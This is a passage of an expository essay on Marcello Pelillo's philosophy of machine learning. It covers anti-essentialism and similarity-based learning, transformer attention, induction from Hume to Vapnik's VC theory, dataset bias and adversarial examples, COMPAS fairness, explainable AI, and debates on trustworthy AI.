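The parallel is inexact in a way that Pelillo and Scantamburlo do not discuss. Darwin changed biologists' view of what a species is, whereas a programmer who replaces features with similarities changes how a computer represents its data and can leave categories such as "tumour" and "healthy tissue" unchanged.

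They see signs of a transition in machine learning in kernel methods, clustering methods that work on pairs of objects, and collective classification, in which a program labels linked items together. They call the move to kernels only partial, because a kernel still implies a feature space, as in the example with −1, 0 and 1. The organisers of a NIPS workshop on learning similarities reported that interest had been strong for a decade, but that most of the work had concentrated on one approach, which amounts to stretching and rotating an existing feature space.

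### Objections and an ally

In *Machine learning and essentialism*, Kristina Šekrst and Sandro Skansi (2022) of the University of Zagreb say they think the link to essentialism holds only for some kinds of machine learning. They accept that a programmer who lists pointed ears and four legs as the features of a cat is acting a little like an essentialist. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is often different because the network learns its own features, which can be anything that helps to predict the answer. They describe this way of learning as "a certain kind of accidentalism". One system they mention was apparently good at recognising horses but was relying on a copyright watermark in the pictures, which is not essential to a horse.

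They also argue that success in machine learning is not evidence that essences exist. In supervised learning, people supply the labels, so a program that learns to tell cats from dogs has learned a distinction people had already made. The argument is sound, but it only slightly weakens Pelillo's claim, which is about what researchers assume, not whether essences exist.

A more serious difficulty comes from their comparison of feature vectors with Rosch's prototypes. In a simple example that is not in their article, four animals are described by four yes-or-no features, with the vectors (0, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0). Each differs from the prototype (1, 1, 1, 1) in just one feature, so a program that measures distance from the prototype will put all four in the same category, even though no feature is common to all four. Feature vectors can therefore represent Wittgenstein's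 overlapping resemblance, and using them does not commit anyone to essences.

Duin is closer to Pelillo. According to Pelillo's editorial, Duin argued in the special issue that an anti-essentialist outlook makes the best sense of his method, which describes objects by how much they differ from one another. On 37steps, he explains that features describe isolated aspects of an object and can miss others that matter, whereas comparing two whole objects can account for every significant difference. *The Similarity Between Dissimilarities*, by Tax, Cheplygina, Duin and others (2016), gives molecules and teams of people as examples. It is hard to capture everything about a team in one list of numbers, because much depends on how its members interact.

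This approach still involves expert judgement, since experts often design the measure of difference. Duin seems comfortable with that. In *The Origin of Patterns*, a 2021 article that Pelillo edited, he argues that patterns arise from the observer's knowledge during observation. People can see a chair in a tree stump, for example. Šekrst and Skansi also trace the categories in machine learning to people, but they disagree with Duin about method, since they would choose whatever works best for the task.

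### Deep learning and the 2013 forecast

In 2013 Pelillo and Scantamburlo cautiously expected researchers to move from feature vectors towards relations. None of the works above checks this forecast against later deep-learning systems, so the comparison that follows does not come from them.

According to the NIPS programme, Richard Socher spoke in another session on the day of the 2011 workshop, presenting neural networks that learn vectors for phrases and sentences. Learned vectors of this kind have since become standard. A large language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. Pelillo and Scantamburlo had named proteins and images as cases in which experts struggle to define good features. Networks now learn useful vectors for both from examples, without hand-defined features. The forecast was therefore wrong about representation,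 because vectors are more widespread than they were in 2013.

On context it did much better. Most language models use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. For every word, the network computes three further vectors, q, k and v. It then compares word i with each word j that it can draw on, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

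where d is the length of the vectors q and k. The result for word i is the weighted sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, which the network uses to update the word's vector. Suppose that in "river bank" the score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d is 2 when the network compares "bank" with "river" and 1 when it compares "bank" with itself. The weights are then about 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the update comes from "river". The same word ends up with different vectors in different sentences.

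This step, known as attention, is relational in Pelillo's sense, since the outcome depends on how the words compare with one another. But the network calculates the comparisons from vectors, much as Pavan and Pelillo did with pixels. Pelillo and Scantamburlo had traced the reliance on vectors and the neglect of context to the same essentialist attitude, but transformers rely heavily on both vectors and context, so a method can evidently use vectors without neglecting context.

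Essentialism looks weaker than it did in 2013, though for a reason closer to Šekrst and Skansi's. A single number in a learned vector seldom has a clear meaning, so it is hard to call it an essential property of anything. But their point about labels needs some revision. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to sort into categories first. The model still picks up human categories from the way people use words.

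## Induction, explanation and trust in learning machines

Pelillo has presented much of his case for philosophy in lectures to engineers and scientists. On 19 September 2016 he and Scantamburlo gave a tutorial at ECML-PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, in Riva del Garda. He covered the theory of knowledge and she covered ethics. In Trieste he reused much of his half of the tutorial and added a long part on machine learning and society. A 2024 tutorial with his doctoral student Martina Mattioli added causality and explanation.

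Pelillo almost certainly gave the Trieste talk on Friday 23 November 2018, as the school's programme lists it, although his title slide gives the year as 2017. In 2017 that date was a Thursday, and his slides already show AI4EU, which began in 2019, as a current project. He had used the same title for a talk at a German pattern recognition conference in 2017.

In the abstract of that earlier talk, Pelillo grants that Einstein and Weinberg each have a point about philosophy. He sides with Einstein, but claims only that knowing the philosophical questions behind one's field can help and "can't do any harm". His description of machine learning as the continuation of epistemology is bolder. It implies that people who build learning programs are using algorithms to work on an old philosophical problem, how to get from experience to general knowledge. Pelillo and Scantamburlo (2016), in *Philosophy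 Meets Machine Learning*, quote the philosopher Kevin Korb, who considered machine learning and the philosophy of science "in large measure, one". Most of the slides in both lectures are quotations, and many contradict one another, so they show what Pelillo thinks is worth discussing more clearly than what he believes.

### From Hume's bread to Vapnik's theorem

Pelillo begins with Francis Bacon, who in 1620 presented induction as a method that needs little talent, much as a ruler lets anyone draw a straight line. In 1748 Hume objected that although bread has nourished us before, it does not follow that other bread will nourish us tomorrow. We expect it to because the future has so far resembled the past, but using that record as proof is circular. A program that learns from last year's scans and judges this year's relies on the same expectation.

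In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder. In Pelillo's version of the example, a stone is "grue" if it is green and someone observed it before 2018, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald seen before 2018 was green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet the two hypotheses predict different colors for the next emerald. Scientists face this problem whenever they draw a curve through measurements, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points. The usual advice is to choose the simplest curve, but Pelillo asks why.

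Bayesians give each hypothesis h a probability before they see the evidence e, the prior, and then update it with Bayes' theorem:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e).

Both hypotheses correctly predicted the colour of every emerald so far, so P(e | h) is 1 for each of them, and

P(green | e) / P(grue | e) = P(green) / P(grue).

Someone who thought "green" a thousand times more probable than "grue" at the start will still think so after seeing a million emeralds. Most people do favour green, but Pelillo points out that this doesn't explain why. He also mentions Ray Solomonoff's proposal to give higher priors to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. The calculation is intractable, and a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" built in, the grue hypothesis could be the shorter one.

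Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, studied the narrower problem of when a rule that makes few mistakes on its training examples will also make few on new ones. The answer depends on how rich a class of rules the program can choose from. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points, in some arrangement, that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way. For example, the corners of a triangle can be labelled positive or negative in eight ways, and straight lines can produce all eight. However four points are arranged, straight lines cannot produce every labelling, so their VC dimension in a plane is 3.

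If h now stands for the VC dimension and n for the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √{[h(log(2n/h) + 1) − log(δ/4)] / n},

where R(f) is the error rate on new cases and R_emp(f) the error rate on the training examples. For straight lines and a probability of 95%, the square root is about 0.16 with 1,000 examples and 0.02 with 100,000. A line that gets 5% of 100,000 training examples wrong should therefore get at most about 7% of new cases wrong.

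Karl Popper held that no number of observations can establish a universal law but a single counterexample can refute it, so a scientific theory has to rule something out. A class of rules rich enough to produce every possible labelling excludes nothing, so it does not meet this requirement. Pelillo and Scantamburlo, building on work by Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vapnik, state that a class is falsifiable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

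Popper had a measure similar to the VC dimension, but his is the largest number of points that the rules can divide in every possible way wherever the points lie. For straight lines that number is 2, because no line can separate the middle of three points in a row from the outer two. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni suggested that Popper's theory would improve if it used the VC dimension instead.

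The equivalence is awkward for Pelillo because nearest-neighbour classification, about the simplest similarity-based method, would count as unfalsifiable. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new object the label of the most similar known example. It often works well, but its VC dimension is infinite, as his own slides show. Large neural networks are also a problem, because their VC dimension can exceed the number of training examples. The square root is then greater than 1, so it places no limit on the error rate.

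Vapnik's theorem does not refute Hume either. It assumes that old and new cases come independently from one fixed probability distribution, which is a precise form of the assumption Hume said nobody could prove. It also does not help with grue. If all the training emeralds date from before 2018, "green" and "grue" agree on every stone from that distribution, and the theorem covers no others. It does show how much evidence a learner needs if we grant that the future will resemble the past. Popper would probably not have welcomed even that, since he called induction "a myth". "Continuation" is still a fair word for this kind of work, because Hume had no way to calculate how much evidence a learner needs.

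Pelillo also discusses how people arrive at hypotheses. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had a major idea just as he stepped into a carriage. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought no machine could take over this creative step, but the AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought intuition was simply recognition. Pelillo doesn't resolve the disagreement, but if Simon was right, scientific discovery is a form of pattern recognition.

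### Biased data and fooled classifiers

New cases often come from a different distribution than the training examples. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested how well programs trained on one collection of images recognised objects in others. They concluded that the datasets of the time were "better than nothing, but not by much" as preparation for the real world. Collecting more pictures also has limits. Theo Pavlidis estimated that a display of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels can show at least 10⁴⁰⁰ meaningful images, far more than any training set could sample densely.

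Classifiers can also fail on images that look ordinary. Most learning methods assume that objects close to each other probably share a label. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. To see how this can happen, suppose a simplified classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. An attacker who changes every pixel value by only 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by 10. Other researchers fooled face recognition systems with specially printed spectacle frames, or produced meaningless patterns that networks classified as familiar objects with high confidence.

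Pelillo connects these failures with the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's idea that different creatures have different "similarity-spaces", and asks whether machines differ from us in this way. The question matters for his research programme because a method that starts from similarities depends on how a person or machine measured them. His research on data poisoning deals instead with attacks on the training data.

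His main example of social harm is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of African Americans and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of African Americans and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same risk for both groups.

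Both sides can be right, as a made-up example shows. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and a program flags 40 of them and 10 others. In a second group of 100, 20 will reoffend, and the program flags 16 of them and 4 others. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct and the program catches 80% of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20% of the people who won't reoffend in the first group (10 of 50) and only 5% in the second (4 of 80). In the COMPAS figures, the errors fell more heavily on African Americans, but this doesn't prove that the program overestimated their risk. Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest.

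Defendants could not easily check any of this, because they could not see how COMPAS arrived at a score. Pelillo presents both sides of the debate about such opacity. The computer scientist Rich Caruana warned that an unintelligible model may be unsafe to use even if it is highly accurate on test data. The machine learning researcher Pierre Baldi replied, in effect, that we trust our brains all the time without knowing how they work. Pelillo answers that "sometimes we should" care about opacity. Judges usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and in many countries so do banks that refuse loans.

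### What counts as an explanation?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on giving people understandable reasons for what a model outputs. Its critics complain that nobody has settled what an explanation is. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, compare the field with the much older debate about explanation in science. In both, they argue, explanation became a goal late. The physicists Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem wanted theories to describe nature, not explain it, and AI researchers long cared mostly about accurate predictions. The main parallels are:

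| Explanation in philosophy of science | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Deduction from general laws | Expert systems that apply explicit rules |
| Factors that change an event's probability | Scores for the importance of each feature; simple approximations of a model |
| What would change if someone intervened | Counterfactual explanations |
| Dependence on who is asking, and why | Explanations suited to different users |
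| Top-down accounts that unify many phenomena | Global explanations of a whole model |
| Bottom-up accounts of how parts work | Local explanations of a single decision |

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular conditions. An oar looks bent, for instance, because of the laws of refraction and because half of it is under water. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that helped doctors choose drugs against infections, worked in much the same way and could show a doctor its reasoning. A lending program of this type might have a rule to refuse anyone who earns less than €20,000. If an applicant earns €18,000, the refusal follows logically.

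Most machine-learning models have no such rules. SHAP, a popular method, instead uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features. Suppose the average applicant has a 50% chance of approval. For one applicant, taking account of income alone lowers this to 30%, debts alone to 40%, and both together to 10%. Income lowers the chance by 20 points if SHAP counts it first and by 30 if it counts it second, so its share is the average, −25 points. The share of the debts, calculated the same way, is −15 points, and the two shares add up to the full drop of 40.

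A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision, such as an extra €2,000 of income. Mattioli and colleagues match this with the philosopher James Woodward's view that C causes E if intervening on C changes E. They also distinguish counterfactual explanations from contrastive ones, which answer "Why x rather than y?" and need not involve anything hypothetical.

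They are sceptical about simple stand-ins for complex models, such as the linear formula that LIME fits to a model's behaviour around one case. They argue that there is no basis for saying a stand-in explains the original model's decision unless the two are formally linked. A rough approximation also fails Hempel's requirement that an explanation be true, since it is strictly false. Formal methods avoid the problem by finding a minimal set of facts sufficient for the model's output, but they are less widely used.

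Mattioli and colleagues conclude that the philosophy of science and AI both moved gradually from deductive to statistical explanation, and that they arrived independently at several of the same ideas. The broad pattern is there, but the causes differed. Philosophers turned against Hempel's model because of its flaws. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow lets us deduce the pole's height but does not explain it. AI researchers largely moved on from expert systems because learned models performed better. The formal methods also go against the general trend, since they return to logic. And the researchers who introduced counterfactual explanations to AI drew on philosophical work, so at least that idea did not arise independently.

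The pairing of mechanisms with local explanations is the loosest. A mechanistic explanation shows how a system's parts produce a result, whereas LIME and SHAP use only the system's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace the computations inside a network, would be a closer match, but Mattioli and colleagues do not discuss it.

### Mattioli's thesis

Mattioli's doctoral thesis, *The Epistemology of Explainable AI* (2026), which Pelillo supervised, builds on the 2024 paper. Her most original proposal is "relational empiricism", the idea that knowledge depends on structured relations between data, models and observed phenomena. She draws on Rudolf Carnap and other logical empiricists, who wanted to give scientific knowledge a logical structure based on observation. Pelillo had applied relations mainly to how a program represents and categorizes objects, and Mattioli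 extends them to how it justifies its conclusions. Relational empiricism is a way of interpreting machine learning. It does not solve Hume's problem, because a relation between a model and past data guarantees nothing about new data.

She also classifies black-box models by how observable and how determinate they are. In a chapter on medicine, she compares Western and Chinese ideas of causality and asks what doctors need from an explanation. A model may find that a symptom and a disease usually occur together, but a doctor also has to know whether treating one will affect the other.

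Mattioli writes that large language models have made these questions more pressing, because the models seem to produce knowledge while their workings stay opaque. She does not analyse any particular model. The works cited here contain no statement by Pelillo from 2023 to 2026 on the risks of language models, on how governments should regulate AI or on catastrophic risk.

### Machines people can trust

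Pelillo's interest in the ethics of machine learning predates the work on explanation. On 16 December 2016 the European Centre for Living Technology in Venice, which he then directed, hosted a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy, the IEEE SMC Society's *The Human Use of Machine Learning* (2016). The title echoes a 1950 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned against letting machines decide our conduct before we have examined the principles they act on.

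Five of the speakers later wrote chapters for Pelillo and Scantamburlo's essay collection *Machines We Trust* (2021), so the book probably grew out of the workshop. By then Scantamburlo was a postdoctoral researcher at the centre and had moved from the philosophy of pattern recognition to the ethics of data science. The editors regard questions about knowledge and ethics as two aspects of the same problem, since deciding whether a program's behaviour is acceptable requires a close look at how it learns. The publisher's description optimistically presents AI as a possible ally of humanity.

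In the book's introductory first part, Nello Cristianini argues that AI overcame its early technical problems by taking on "ethical debts", such as lost privacy and opaque decisions. The second part covers bias, explanation, unintended consequences and prediction. In the third, on future prospects, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach discuss how to make models intelligible to the different people who build and use them. The machine-learning researcher Robert Williamson also considers how AI might guide moral reasoning.

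In *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs*, a review of the book, Politi (2022) doubts that it makes sense to speak of trustworthy AI in general. He starts from philosophers' distinction between trust and reliance. We rely on a hammer, which can disappoint but not betray us, whereas a person we trust can do both. He thinks AI falls somewhere in between because it is an inanimate tool that takes part in our reasoning.

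His doubts come from comparing two of the chapters. Federico Cabitza, writing about medicine, warns that even an unbiased and fully explainable system may do harm, because doctors may trust it too much or stop thinking for themselves. He suggests building in some friction, for example by having the system offer several answers that the doctor must choose from. Francesco Amigoni and Viola Schiaffonati, writing about robots and driverless cars, point out that explanations come after the event, while the public needs to know beforehand that a car will behave safely. They recommend experiments under realistic conditions.

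Neither proposal transfers easily to the other's field. A car that keeps asking a passenger to choose between answers is no longer driverless, and a hospital cannot readily test a diagnostic aid the way engineers test a vehicle. Politi also sees a problem with the experiments, since a system that keeps learning may change during testing. He recommends starting from particular cases and working towards tentative general rules.

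Politi is tempted to say that "the essence of AI is to change" with the device and the task. This is close to Pelillo's anti-essentialism, applied to AI itself. Systems that are all called AI need not share a property that would make them all trustworthy. The argument is weaker for large language models, because the same model may both summarise patient records and write software, and some of its faults can carry over from one task to the other.
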